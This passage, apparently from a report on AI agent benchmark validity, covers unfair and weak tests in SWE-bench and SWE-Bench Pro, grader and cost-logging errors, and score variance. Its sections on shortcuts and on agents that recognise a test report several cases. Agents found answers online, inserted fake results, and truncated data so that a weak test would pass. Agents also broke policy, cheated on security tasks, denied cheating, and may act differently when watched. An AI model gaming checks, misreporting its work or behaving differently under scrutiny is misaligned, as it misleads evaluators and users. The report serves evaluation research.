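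The second fault, a test of unstated requirements, affects a SymPy task about the function `nthroot_mod`. Given numbers a, n and p, the function looks for values of x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the bug report, the function misses the answer x = 0 when a = 17 × 17, n = 5 and p = 17. That answer is valid because 17 divides both 0⁵ and 17 × 17. An agent can fix this by adding a check for the case where p divides a. But the human developers' change addressed three bug reports at once, and it also extended the function to values of p that are not prime. The hidden tests cover all three reports, although the agent sees only one. OpenAI often saw models make the requested repair and then fail the tests for the other two.

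The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that OpenAI selected because a strong model kept failing them, and unfair tests are one of the main reasons a strong model would. The 82 tasks are 16% of the whole benchmark. The true share is at least that high, but for tests that reject correct solutions it is probably not much higher, since o3 reliably passed the 362 tasks that nobody re-examined. Even this minimum is well above the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives as an earlier estimate. The audit does not establish how often the tests accept incorrect solutions.

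If no agent could pass the 82 tasks, about 16% of the total, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, leaving little room to measure improvement over the best agent's 80.9%. Some agents did pass tasks they should have failed. GPT-5.2, for example, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter named `edit_only` that the instructions never spell out, but the model's written reasoning referred to Django adding such a parameter around version 4.1. Flawed tasks can therefore help detect contamination, because an agent that passes one has probably seen the answer.

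GPT-5 questioned three other models about each task in SWE-bench Verified for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out details, and every model tested had memorized parts of the benchmark. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where the same method had found fewer and milder cases of memorization.

### Three months of trust in SWE-Bench Pro

In May 2026 a startup called Datacurve challenged that choice. As VentureBeat reported, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from SWE-Bench Pro, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had an AI judge decide whether each solution really worked. The benchmark's tests wrongly accepted solutions in 8.5% of cases and wrongly rejected them in 24%.

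Both figures must be shares of all the runs reviewed, not the false-accept and false-reject rates defined earlier. VentureBeat puts the overall share of wrong verdicts at 32%, and the two figures add up to about that. If 8.5% were the error rate on wrong solutions and 24% the rate on correct ones, the overall rate would have to lie between them. If half the runs had passed, for example, 17% of the passes would have been undeserved and 48% of the failures would have been correct solutions. Whatever the pass rate was, the score understated the agents' success by 24 − 8.5 = 15.5 points.

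The estimate is also less precise than one from 900 independent runs. An unfair test tends to fail every agent that attempts the task, so the effective sample size is closer to 30 than to 900. If a reviewer found ten faulty tasks in a random 30, the share in the whole benchmark would probably be between 19% and 51%.

Datacurve was also promoting a product. It published the audit with DeepSWE, its own benchmark of 113 programming tasks, and used the same method to report error rates of 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE's graders. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve's staff wrote the tasks from scratch, which limits contamination, and wrote tests meant to check what a program does rather than how it is built. Leading models' scores span 70 points on DeepSWE and 30 on SWE-Bench Pro. A wide spread helps buyers compare models, but it does not show that the graders are accurate.

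OpenAI published its own audit of SWE-Bench Pro in July. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and agents' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final call, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In parallel, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Neither group examined the other 445 tasks in depth, so the estimate excludes any faults the filter missed.

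Agents could still pass some broken tasks. The best models by then passed 80.3% of the public tasks, or 587, but even the lower count of broken tasks left only 531 sound ones. So at least 56 passes were on broken tasks, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Some of those tasks had tests that accepted incomplete work. On others, an agent may have guessed or remembered a detail that the task left out. A reader therefore could not subtract 30% for broken tasks and treat 70% as the highest possible score.

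### How engineers repaired it

In October 2026, Scale AI, the company that maintains SWE-Bench Pro, released a repaired version of the benchmark with Reflection AI, another AI company. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail what fixing a benchmark takes.

An automated audit flagged 387 of the 731 tasks, and engineers revised them in batches until about 700 passed a repeat of the audit. The team then ran two new audits on the whole set. In one, an AI agent compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution, and a person reviewed the flags. In the other, four strong agents attempted every task, and an AI judge read each failure and decided whether the agent or the task was at fault. The two audits flagged 200 tasks in total, including 39 found only by reviewing failures. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours, about two per flagged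 task, deciding which flags were justified.

The engineers required the instructions to state every behaviour that a hidden test checks, without revealing how the reference solution achieves it. They never changed a test to fit an instruction, and they removed the task if the test itself was at fault. To check each repaired instruction, a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, wrote a solution from the new text alone. The repair counted only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This directly checks for the faults in the pylint and SymPy tasks, because someone working from the instructions alone could guess an unstated name only by luck.

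The table gives the reason for the main change to each task.

| Fault | Tasks repaired | Tasks removed | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something unstated | 119 | 22 | Correct work fails |
| Instructions contradict tests | 10 | 5 | Correct work fails |
| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 | Task is too easy |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 | Wrong work passes |
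| Grading software or environment | 228 | 19 | Correct work fails |
| Miscellaneous | 15 | 6 | Varies |

The total of 480 tasks, or 66% of the benchmark, is also easy to misquote. It counts every task that the team changed or dropped. Nearly half of these only needed changes to grading files, such as a shorter list of tests to run, and many of those may never have produced a wrong verdict.

There is good evidence that repairing the instructions mattered. One task asks the agent to scan the applications on a Mac and, when an application's name is unreadable, to use the name of its folder instead. The old instructions did not specify whether to keep the ending ".app". Agents reported "Sample.app", but the test accepted only "Sample", and no agent had solved the task. Once the instructions mentioned the ending, all five systems that Dan and colleagues tried solved it. They traced 27 instruction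 repairs in this way. Of these, 18 concerned tasks that every earlier configuration had failed, and all the frontier systems now solve 15 of those 18.

On the 642 tasks that remain, the best agent, Claude Opus 5 running in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, scores 99.4%, failing four tasks. Newer models account for part of the rise from July's 80.3%, but much of the apparent room for improvement was error in the benchmark, and repairing it revealed saturation. The benchmark still separates weaker systems, with scores starting at 87.2%, and a subset of 51 hard tasks separates them further, with scores from 52.9% to 98.0%. Even the hard subset is of no use for ranking the top four systems.

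### Passes that should have been failures

The repair team found weak tests harder to deal with than unfair ones. Its engineers wrote no new tests apart from one added line, so they had to remove nearly every task whose tests they found inadequate. Other researchers have since looked for weak tests by auditing only attempts that passed.

*TestJack* (Shuangjie Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI agent to check 4,487 solutions that had been marked as passing on five coding benchmarks. For each solution, the agent breaks the instructions into separate requirements, looks for one that the solution may violate, and writes a new test for it. The test counts only if the reference solution passes it and the solution being checked fails it. A second AI agent, working from the instructions and not from the reference solution, then judges whether the instructions required the tested behaviour.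 By this standard, 34.4% of the solutions should not have passed.

The rate was lowest on SWE-bench Verified, at 7.6%, compared with 29.2% on the original SWE-Bench Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE. One of the rejected DeepSWE solutions was supposed to save compressed snapshots of a program. The AI agent that wrote it had cut off the end of the compressed data to make the file shorter. The official test compared only the lengths, so it passed the solution even though nobody could have opened the file.

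These results contradict Datacurve's assessment of its own graders. TestJack's rejections on DeepSWE amount to 20% of all runs, whereas Datacurve found 0.3%. The runs were different, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. A judge reading a solution to see whether it works is probably more lenient than an agent trying to break it. Another rejected solution handles slices of a list correctly, including reversed ones, except when a program assigns a list to its own reverse. That is a real bug, but whether it means the agent failed the task depends on how strict one wants to be, and a buyer and a benchmark designer might well answer differently.

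TestJack may be too strict. Yao and colleagues also built a reduced version, which audits a few solutions per task and reruns the resulting tests on all the others. It rejected 1,822 of the DeepSWE passes, while the full version rejected 1,240, and the two agreed on only about 900 rejections. The researchers attribute most of the disagreement to vague instructions. The method also has no human baseline. The reference solution can't serve as one, because TestJack keeps only the tests that solution passes. These figures therefore don't show whether a competent engineer's first attempt would do better than the agents. Running the same audit on independent human solutions, like the ones from the blind trials, would allow a fair comparison.

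Even so, the results cast some doubt on the 99.4%. Yao and colleagues ran one agent twice on each of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks and rejected 219 of its passes. The 89 tasks the repair team removed can account for at most 178 of these, at two runs each. At least 41 must belong to tasks still in the benchmark, nearly all of which have unchanged tests.

Weak tests do not always lead to wrong verdicts. *SWE-ABS* (2026), a method for writing stronger tests without looking at any agent's work, found weak tests in 251 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks. Yet TestJack rejected only 61 of 805 passes on that benchmark. Most agents that passed the weak tests had solved the problem anyway, which fits the earlier calculation that false accepts matter less when most of an agent's work is correct.

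### From a sound score to a claim about an ability

Even if every task in a benchmark were fair and every verdict correct, the score would show only how many of those tasks an agent can do. Most benchmark developers give little support for any broader claim.

In November 2025, Bean and colleagues published a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, for which 29 experts filled in a questionnaire on each paper. They found that 78.2% of papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of these definitions were contested, as for harmlessness. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 27%, the developers chose at least some of the material because it was easy to obtain. Such material can mislead. For example, questions from an exam that bans calculators use convenient numbers, so a model that does well on them may still struggle with awkward ones. Only 16%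 of papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The review covers papers from 2018 to 2024, and most of the benchmarks were not for agents. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged only 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, this would mean giving the same answer about three times in four. The broad pattern should hold despite this disagreement, but small differences between percentages are unreliable.

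In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) uses an idea from the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl (1955) to explain what would be enough to support a claim such as "this model can reason". The idea is that an ability gets its meaning from its place in a network of relations to particular tasks and to other abilities. Reasoning, for instance, involves continuing sequences and solving logic puzzles. It should go along with good working memory and, in Freiesleben's example, have little to do with emotional intelligence.

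Researchers should write down such a network before they build any test. They then make a benchmark for each task and check that the questions represent the task, that two independently built benchmarks of it give similar results, and that the score predicts the outcome people care about, such as correctly completed tax forms. The score for the ability is a weighted average of the task scores. Finally, they compare many models to see whether the scores rise and fall together where the network implies they should and not elsewhere.

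Freiesleben prefers this to two rival accounts. Under the first, a test is valid only if the ability exists inside the test-taker and causes the score, which is hard to establish for a language model. Under the second, validity depends on whether each conclusion drawn from a score is justified, but this gives little help in working out what the ability is.

To support a claim about software engineering ability, a coding benchmark would need to test design, code review and handling unclear requests as well as bug repair. It would also need evidence that the combined score predicts how an agent performs on a real team. A score of 99.4% on repairs and feature changes in 11 public projects is one part of the evidence needed for such a claim.

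The requirement that scores for unrelated abilities should not correlate is the hardest to apply to AI. Epoch AI found that most benchmarks rank models in much the same order, so a test of almost anything will correlate with a test of reasoning. The correlation might reflect a real general ability in models that has no counterpart in the human theory, or a fault that the benchmarks share. Freiesleben concedes that when theory and data conflict, there may be no simple way to tell which is wrong, and suggests suspecting the benchmarks first. This is sensible for now, given how many faults the audits have found, but if researchers always did this, they would never test a mistaken theory.

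### How far AI reviewers can take over

People who expect capability to matter most can reasonably reply that the progress that exposes bad tests also provides the means to fix them. In physics, for example, experts reviewed six benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) and found that 63% of the error cases they audited came from errors in the benchmarks themselves. In many cases the model had solved the problem correctly and the reference solution was wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (2026), which uses unpublished research-level problems, marks final answers automatically, so a mistake in its answer key would also cause it to mark correct work as wrong.

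Once an agent is nearly always right, an answer that differs from the key is a good reason to check the key, because broken tasks then account for a larger share of the agent's failures. But re-marking only the answers that a grader failed can raise a score and never lower it, and it misses errors that the agent and the key share.

OpenAI's July audit allows a more direct comparison of AI and human reviewers. When the AI agents put a flagged task in a category of fault, the engineers' judgements overlapped with theirs in 74% of cases. This often-cited figure does not show how often the two would agree on whether a randomly chosen task is sound, because all these tasks were already under suspicion. "Not broken" was never the engineers' most common verdict on a flagged task, which is encouraging for the AI reviewers. But the agents named weak tests as the main problem in only 4.1% of the benchmark,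 compared with 9.4% for the engineers. The AI reviewers were worst at noticing this fault, which makes AI agents look more capable than they are.

Engineers on the repair project were harder to convince. They rejected the flags on 45 of the 200 tasks, mostly claims that the instructions gave away the solution. Missed faults were a bigger problem than false alarms. The new audits flagged those 200 from about 700 tasks that had already passed the team's earlier automated audit, so one AI reviewer had missed roughly a hundred real faults that others later caught. Auditing with different methods was more useful here than repeating the same audit.

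Requiring auditors to demonstrate a flaw also helps. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol audit 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection for training agents. To declare a test unfair, a model had to produce a different fix that the test rejected. On 374 tasks, mostly ones where the two models disagreed or were unsure, they reviewed each other's evidence and debated it, which cleared 171 tasks. Both models confirmed unfair tests in 963 tasks, or 43% of those they audited, and they remained divided on 128. Only 184 of 588 attempted repairs produced a task that gave away no part of the solution and passed a repeat audit.

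The reply is right about detection, which has become fast and fairly cheap and improves with each generation of models. But in 2026 engineers still spent hundreds of hours deciding what tasks should require and rewriting them so that someone unfamiliar with them could succeed. There is also little support here for the idea that testing gives a company a lasting competitive advantage, since OpenAI and Scale AI published their findings and every rival can now use the repaired benchmark.

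### Checks worth running

The easiest check is to run two dummy agents on every task. One does nothing and should always fail, and the other submits the reference solution and should always pass. The repaired SWE-Bench Pro meets both conditions, while τ-bench's airline tasks would have failed the check immediately. But the check misses the fault in the pylint task, where the reference solution passes because the tests were written around it. To catch that kind of fault, a person or a strong agent has to work from the instructions alone.

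Tasks on which every agent gets the same result are worth checking next. If every agent fails a task that seems easy, the test is often unfair, and if every agent passes one that seems hard, the task may have a shortcut. Zhu and colleagues found CVE-Bench's open server this way.

To learn how far off a score is, reviewers need a random sample that includes both passes and failures. The corrected success rate is the score, minus the share of all runs that passed wrongly, plus the share that failed wrongly. The sample should cover many tasks, because runs on the same task tend to share its faults. If reviewers read 60 passes from 60 different tasks and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of passes are wrong. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 passes, again with no mistakes. The full version of TestJack cost roughly $9 per pass, based on Yao and colleagues'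 figures for three of their benchmarks. A sample of 300 would therefore cost about $2,700, and someone would also need time to settle the doubtful cases.

Dan and colleagues advise maintainers to number each version of a benchmark and to release every grade, because stronger agents keep running into faults that weaker ones never reached. Version numbers also prevent readers from treating scores on different versions as comparable. An agent that scored 80% on the original SWE-Bench Pro may be as good as one that scores 95% on the repaired version, and only running both on the same version can settle it.

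## Inspection of run records and scoring code

A published score can be wrong even when the tasks are sound and the tests are fair. After the agent's last step, software has to register that the run is over, start the grader, store the verdict and add up the cost. A fault in any of these steps can change the result without causing an error message. The score also doesn't show whether an agent that passed did the work or found the answer somewhere, or whether an agent that got a zero failed the task or was never graded. Finding out requires reading the run record and checking the code that turned it into a score.

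### What the logs of 21,730 runs contained

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. A single program started the runs on hundreds of virtual machines, logged every model call and calculated its cost. The leaderboard, known as HAL, plots accuracy against cost for each combination of model and harness. The researchers released the logs, which contain 2.5 billion tokens.

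The run records were far too extensive to read by hand, so the team used Docent on four of the benchmarks. Docent uses a language model to search run records for behaviour that a researcher has described. The researchers then checked a sample of the flagged records themselves. This check catches false alarms but not behaviour that Docent missed, so the true counts could be higher.

On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, agents found the benchmark's answers online in eight cases. On two science benchmarks, some agents inserted plausible results to pass the tests instead of computing them. Agents booking flights sometimes charged the wrong credit card. Web benchmarks give zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a customer's card details before failing, though any company would consider the leak worse.

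The logs also cast doubt on some failures. In about 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Agents may have met obstacles in successful runs too, so the obstacles did not necessarily cause all of these failures. AssistantBench's instructions told agents not to guess, and some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, withheld correct answers because they were unsure.

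A harness in τ-bench's official code gave the agent worked examples, some of which were actual test tasks, and this invalidated a whole set of results. The team noticed the problem only after paying for the runs, and withdrew the results.

### Runs that the grader never scored

Kapoor and colleagues still missed three errors in their own system. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) found them by recomputing published results from the released files, without running any agents.

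The most striking error concerns τ-bench's airline tasks. HAL ran nine models on them under two harnesses, Tool-Calling, which is specific to the benchmark, and Generalist, which works across many benchmarks. On the 41 of 50 tasks whose reference solution uses the database, Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling, and a reader would naturally conclude that a general-purpose harness lowers accuracy.

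τ-bench grades a conversation only when it formally ends, which happens when the agent hands the customer over to a human or the simulated customer replies with a closing signal. The Generalist agent often sent a last message and stopped, so the signal never came and HAL stored the run as a failure. The grader had graded 98% of the Tool-Calling agent's runs but only 51% of Generalist's. When Liu applied the benchmark's own rule to the ungraded runs, Generalist's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, level with Tool-Calling.

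Most of the gain that produced the tie comes from lookup tasks, which τ-bench passes whenever the database is unchanged, even if the agent has done nothing. On tasks that require a change to the database, Generalist's accuracy rises only from 28% to 33%, although each of the 23 newly passing runs contains the required change. Generalist still trails for seven of the nine models, mostly by a few points. The correction removes the evidence for a large penalty on this benchmark, but does not show that the two harnesses are equally good. Specialised harnesses also scored higher on two other HAL benchmarks, where this fault does not arise.

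HAL's costs were wrong for a different reason. Two layers of logging software recorded the same model response, and the program that totalled costs counted both. Costs were exactly doubled in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. One run of 50 airline tasks appeared to cost $149.98 when it really cost $74.99, and either figure would have looked reasonable. Because the error was uneven, it can make the cheaper of two agents look like the more expensive one. It matters little between models whose prices differ tenfold, but it could easily decide a choice between models with similar prices.

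The third error affects anyone who studies the logs. To find the correct final state of the database, τ-bench's grader runs the reference solution in the agent's environment, which adds the solution's actions to the agent's record. Liu found these added actions in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 cases, the agent had used no tools, but its record contained the complete reference solution.

Liu also used τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, to examine what happens when maintainers change the grader and re-score old runs. An announced and correct fix to its banking tasks moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. New criteria for 14 airline tasks changed 77 of 800 verdicts, some in each direction, and moved models' scores by between −7 and +2.5 points. On telecom tasks, the re-scoring program misclassified four files and rebuilt the environment without some of the tools the agent had used.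 It still produced scores for those files, which were 59 to 82 points lower than before.

HAL's maintainers confirmed their three errors within five weeks and added warnings to the website. By early November 2026 they had not recalculated the costs, and the archived files still contained the errors. Liu's audit also needed a correction. Its first version searched for the grader's actions only at the end of each record, so it counted as ungraded 73 Generalist runs that the grader had scored.

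Two leaderboards are too few to estimate how common such errors are. Liu expects many more, because each error arose from the interaction of two reasonable pieces of software, and other leaderboards combine software in the same way. Closed leaderboards probably have similar faults, since HAL and τ²-bench drew this scrutiny by publishing enough for an outsider to check.

Most of Liu's proposed checks take only a few lines of code. A leaderboard would print the share of runs that reached the grader beside each score, as in "accuracy 30%, graded 51%", so that readers could see how many runs were never graded. It would count each model response once when adding up costs, and label every recorded action with whoever produced it. After a change of grader, it would publish the old and new results side by side. It would also include corrections in the downloadable archive, because a warning on a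 web page does not reach people who already have the files.

### Successes that broke the rules

A grader can run correctly and still pass work that an employer would reject. τ-bench mainly compares the final database with the expected one, so an agent that makes the right booking passes even if it invents a refund rule.

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined τ-bench successes by three models, each of which attempted every airline and retail task four times. A success counted as clean only if the agent followed company policy, described that policy correctly, reported data accurately, did what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered every question. GPT-5 judged the conversations. Depending on the model, 27% to 78% of reported successes broke at least one of these six conditions, as the table shows.

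| Model and domain | Reported success | Clean success | Successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

In retail, Mistral ranks above Kimi on reported success but below it on clean success. GPT-5 leads Mistral by 11 points on reported success and by 42 on clean success. Reported success correctly identified GPT-5 as the best model, which helps the case that the score measures capability, but a buyer who couldn't afford GPT-5 would have wrongly chosen Mistral over Kimi.

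People read all 131 flagged airline successes and agreed with GPT-5 on about 94% to 95% of them for each model. They did not read those that GPT-5 had cleared, so they could not tell how many violations it missed. This matters most for GPT-5's own 27%, because GPT-5 as judge probably overlooks some of the violations it commits as agent. The conditions are also strict, since a wrongly quoted fee disqualifies a success just as an unauthorised cancellation does, and a company might tolerate one but not the other.

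### Equal scores from unequal work

Shortcuts are harder to judge than broken rules, because an agent may earn credit without doing anything forbidden. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces the term *protocol validity* for the requirement that only an agent with the target ability can succeed, which is one half of task validity. The paper applies this requirement to everything the agent can see or change during a run, including files, tools and feedback.

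Under Shao and colleagues' method, an auditor who suspects a shortcut must establish that the benchmark made it available, that the agent used it, and that the grader gave credit for the result. An agent that opens a hidden file but never uses it has not inflated its score. Inflation is the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. The measured differences ranged from 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. These come from cases where the shortcut mattered, so they do not estimate how much a whole benchmark overstates ability.

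The audit covered 2,385 run records from 15 benchmarks, and its verdicts depend on what each benchmark claims to test. One task asked for an efficient sorting procedure and mentioned that the best known solution was public. The agent submitted that solution and received full marks, which the audit counted as misleading. An engineer at work would do the same. The score is misleading only if the benchmark claims to test whether agents can discover algorithms, since it is good evidence that the agent can supply one.

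Agents differ greatly in how often they cheat. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). If both agents scored 80% on a benchmark, cheated at these same rates, and passed every task on which they cheated, Astra would have done the work on about 79% of tasks and Flash on about 17%.

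Cheating rates generalise less reliably to other tasks, because they depend on the opportunities each task offers. Small differences in the tracker also mean little, because it ran each scenario about five times. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1%, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large for chance to explain. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

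*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study by the security company Dreadnode, directly measured how much cheating raises scores. It gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 run records. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold, so subtracting the same amount from every score would not correct the ranking.

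Asking an agent whether it cheated cannot replace reading its run record. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all five cheated and most would not admit it. Because human and AI reviewers can also miss cheating, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants known shortcuts in programming tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one. This gives a reliable count of how often agents take the planted shortcuts, but agents may treat unplanned shortcuts differently.

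### Agents that recognise a test

All these measurements come from tests, but people want to know how an agent behaves in ordinary use. If a model can tell a test from ordinary use, it may behave differently in each.

A simple bound shows how much this could matter. Let q be the share of test runs in which an agent cheats, and r the share in which it recognises the test. In the worst case it cheats only when it does not recognise the test. If it treats such runs like ordinary work, its cheating rate in ordinary use could then be as high as

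q / (1 − r).

If q is 0.8%, the limit is 1.6% when the agent recognises half of its tests and 8% when it recognises nine in ten. If it recognises more than 99.2% of them, the test sets no limit. A low measured rate is therefore reassuring only with an estimate of r, and r is hard to measure because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Recognizing a test can also inflate a model's ability score. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, reports Anthropic's finding in March that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and then found the answers online. Users' questions have no answer key to look up, so that part of the score would not carry over to ordinary use.

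The Dreadnode experiment indirectly measures how far behaviour can shift when a model has reason to expect scrutiny. Its strictest instructions listed forbidden behaviour and included a warning that cheating meant automatic failure. With these instructions, the cheating rate across the models fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, although it rose for four of them. Kouremetis did not test whether the models recognised that they were under scrutiny, and the strict instructions also made clear what counted as cheating, so the fall cannot be attributed to scrutiny alone. Still, a developer who measures cheating under strict instructions should not expect the same rate when customers give none.

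### What benchmark papers disclose

Outsiders can investigate these problems only if the developers say what they ran. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) begins with two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for apparently the same model differed by about ten points. After an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still could not tell which one to cite.

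One study scored eight papers on agent benchmarks and four on static ones, which ask a model for an answer without giving it an environment to work in. Each paper received 0, 0.5 or 1 for its account of the benchmark version, the harness, the model settings, the cost and the types of failure. The average was 0.38 for the agent papers and 0.66 for the static ones. None of the agent papers disclosed the cost of its runs or fully identified its software environment, which requires a digest (a fingerprint computed from the files). Several gave only a version label, which a developer can later attach to different files.

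This was a pilot, and one auditor read each paper once. For two of the agent papers, the auditor could not open the full web version and relied on the abstract and the code repository, so some details recorded as missing may have been in the paper. The original SWE-bench paper received a zero for its harness because it tested models without one. Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge that another auditor might have marked this "not applicable", which would have left it out of the average. Static benchmarks also have less to disclose, which probably accounts for part of the gap. The finding that cost figures are absent depends much less on the auditor's judgement than the averages do.

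### Do the losses multiply?

With faults possible at so many stages, it is tempting to combine them into one figure. *Measurement Without Validity* does this for three stages: creating the tasks, simulating the user and judging the result. If V₁, V₂ and V₃ are the shares of validity that survive each stage, then

V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃.

In the paper's example, the three stages lose 30%, 20% and 25%, which leaves 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42%. The paper calls the model a heuristic, not a proved theorem.

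Multiplying the figures assumes that the losses are independent. Suppose each figure is the share of tasks that a stage leaves undamaged. The share of tasks that remain sound after all three stages could then be anywhere from 25%, if no task is damaged twice, to 70%, if the damage overlaps as much as possible. The 42% lies between these extremes. Overlap is likely, because a vague task will probably confuse both the simulated user and the judge.

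The paper argues that shared biases make 42% too optimistic when one company's models do all three jobs. That may be true, but for a different reason. A judge that shares the task writer's blind spots will report few problems, so someone who relies on it will set each of the three shares too high. Losses the judge misses lower the true total below the product of the shares, while overlapping losses raise it, and the formula can't be used to determine which effect is larger.

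The three numbers also measure different things. The paper measures the simulated user by the correlation between results with simulated and real people, and judging by a statistic of agreement between raters. Multiplying the three numbers does not give a percentage of anything in particular. The paper applied its model to five benchmark configurations but could not calculate V₃ for any of them, so the full product has never been computed for a real benchmark. The paper's underlying evidence is more useful. On τ-bench's retail tasks, for instance, replacing one simulated customer with another changed agents' success rates by up to nine points.

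Counting the results that pass every check avoids having to assume that the checks are independent. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) does this for 84 passes on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. The team checked whether the saved output passed when they ran the grader again, whether the answer came from traceable work, whether the agent's closing claim was true, and whether the result stayed the same over five runs. Only 19 passes (22.6%) met all four conditions. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, 42.2% of 180 passes did. Passes whose grader the team could not re-run were counted as not meeting the conditions, so these figures may understate the share of genuine passes.

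### The record another team needs

If a provider withdraws or silently replaces a model, nobody can repeat the evaluation runs exactly. Another team can still check the original score if the first team kept the following.

| What to keep | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Benchmark version, list of tasks and grader version | Applying the same rule to the same tasks |
| Harness version, instructions, tools, stopping rule and environment digest | Rebuilding the conditions of the run |
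| Exact model name, settings, date and number of attempts | Distinguishing a single attempt from the best of many |
| Every step, labelled as the agent's, the user's or the grader's | Finding shortcuts and broken rules |
| The files or answer the agent submitted | Running the grader again |
| The grader's full output, or a note that it did not run | Separating failed runs from ungraded ones |
| Token use and an identifier for each model response | Recalculating the cost without counting twice |
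| A dated list of known errors, stored with the files | Correcting copies already in circulation |

The submitted files and the grader's code matter most for checking a verdict, because with them another team can re-score the work without paying for new runs. Shortcuts usually leave traces only in the agent's steps, so checking for them requires a record of those steps as well.

Publishing all of this risks contamination, since run records contain solutions. HAL encrypts its archives and publishes the decryption script. This should keep the text out of careless automated collection, but it will not stop anyone who wants to read it, including an agent looking for answers. The developer of a private benchmark could instead give the complete record to an outside auditor and publish only the versions, the share of runs graded, the costs and the auditor's findings.

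## Repeated-run experiments and the precision of scores

Re-scoring saved work can show whether a grader's verdict was right, but evaluators need new runs of the same agent on the same tasks to find out whether it would get the same verdict again.

### Why the same agent gets different scores

A model produces text one token at a time, usually by drawing at random from the likely next tokens. Testers can remove most of this randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, which makes the model always take the most likely token. Small differences remain because servers round numbers differently depending on their hardware and on how many other requests they are handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

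A single early difference can change the rest of a run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs on a Django task at temperature zero that were identical for 93 tokens. Then the model wrote "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

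Other differences come from outside the model. Repeating the runs averages out some of them but not others.

| Source | What differs between two occasions | Do repeated runs average it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling and rounding | The tokens the model produces | Yes |
| Timing | Slow replies use up the time limit | Only if the runs are spread over several days |
| Machine resources | A memory limit stops the agent's programs | No, if every run has the same limit |
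| Live websites | Pages move or change | No, because later runs face a different task |
| Simulated users | The customer's wording, or the model playing the customer | Yes for wording, no for a change of model |
| Graders | A model acting as judge changes its mind, or its maker updates it | Yes for the first, no for the second |

Infrastructure problems can even change which tasks are scored. Epoch AI notes that technical difficulties limited OpenAI to 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks when it tested o3 and o4-mini. A score of 70% on 477 tasks could correspond to anything from 67% to 71% on the full set.

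### Six points from memory limits

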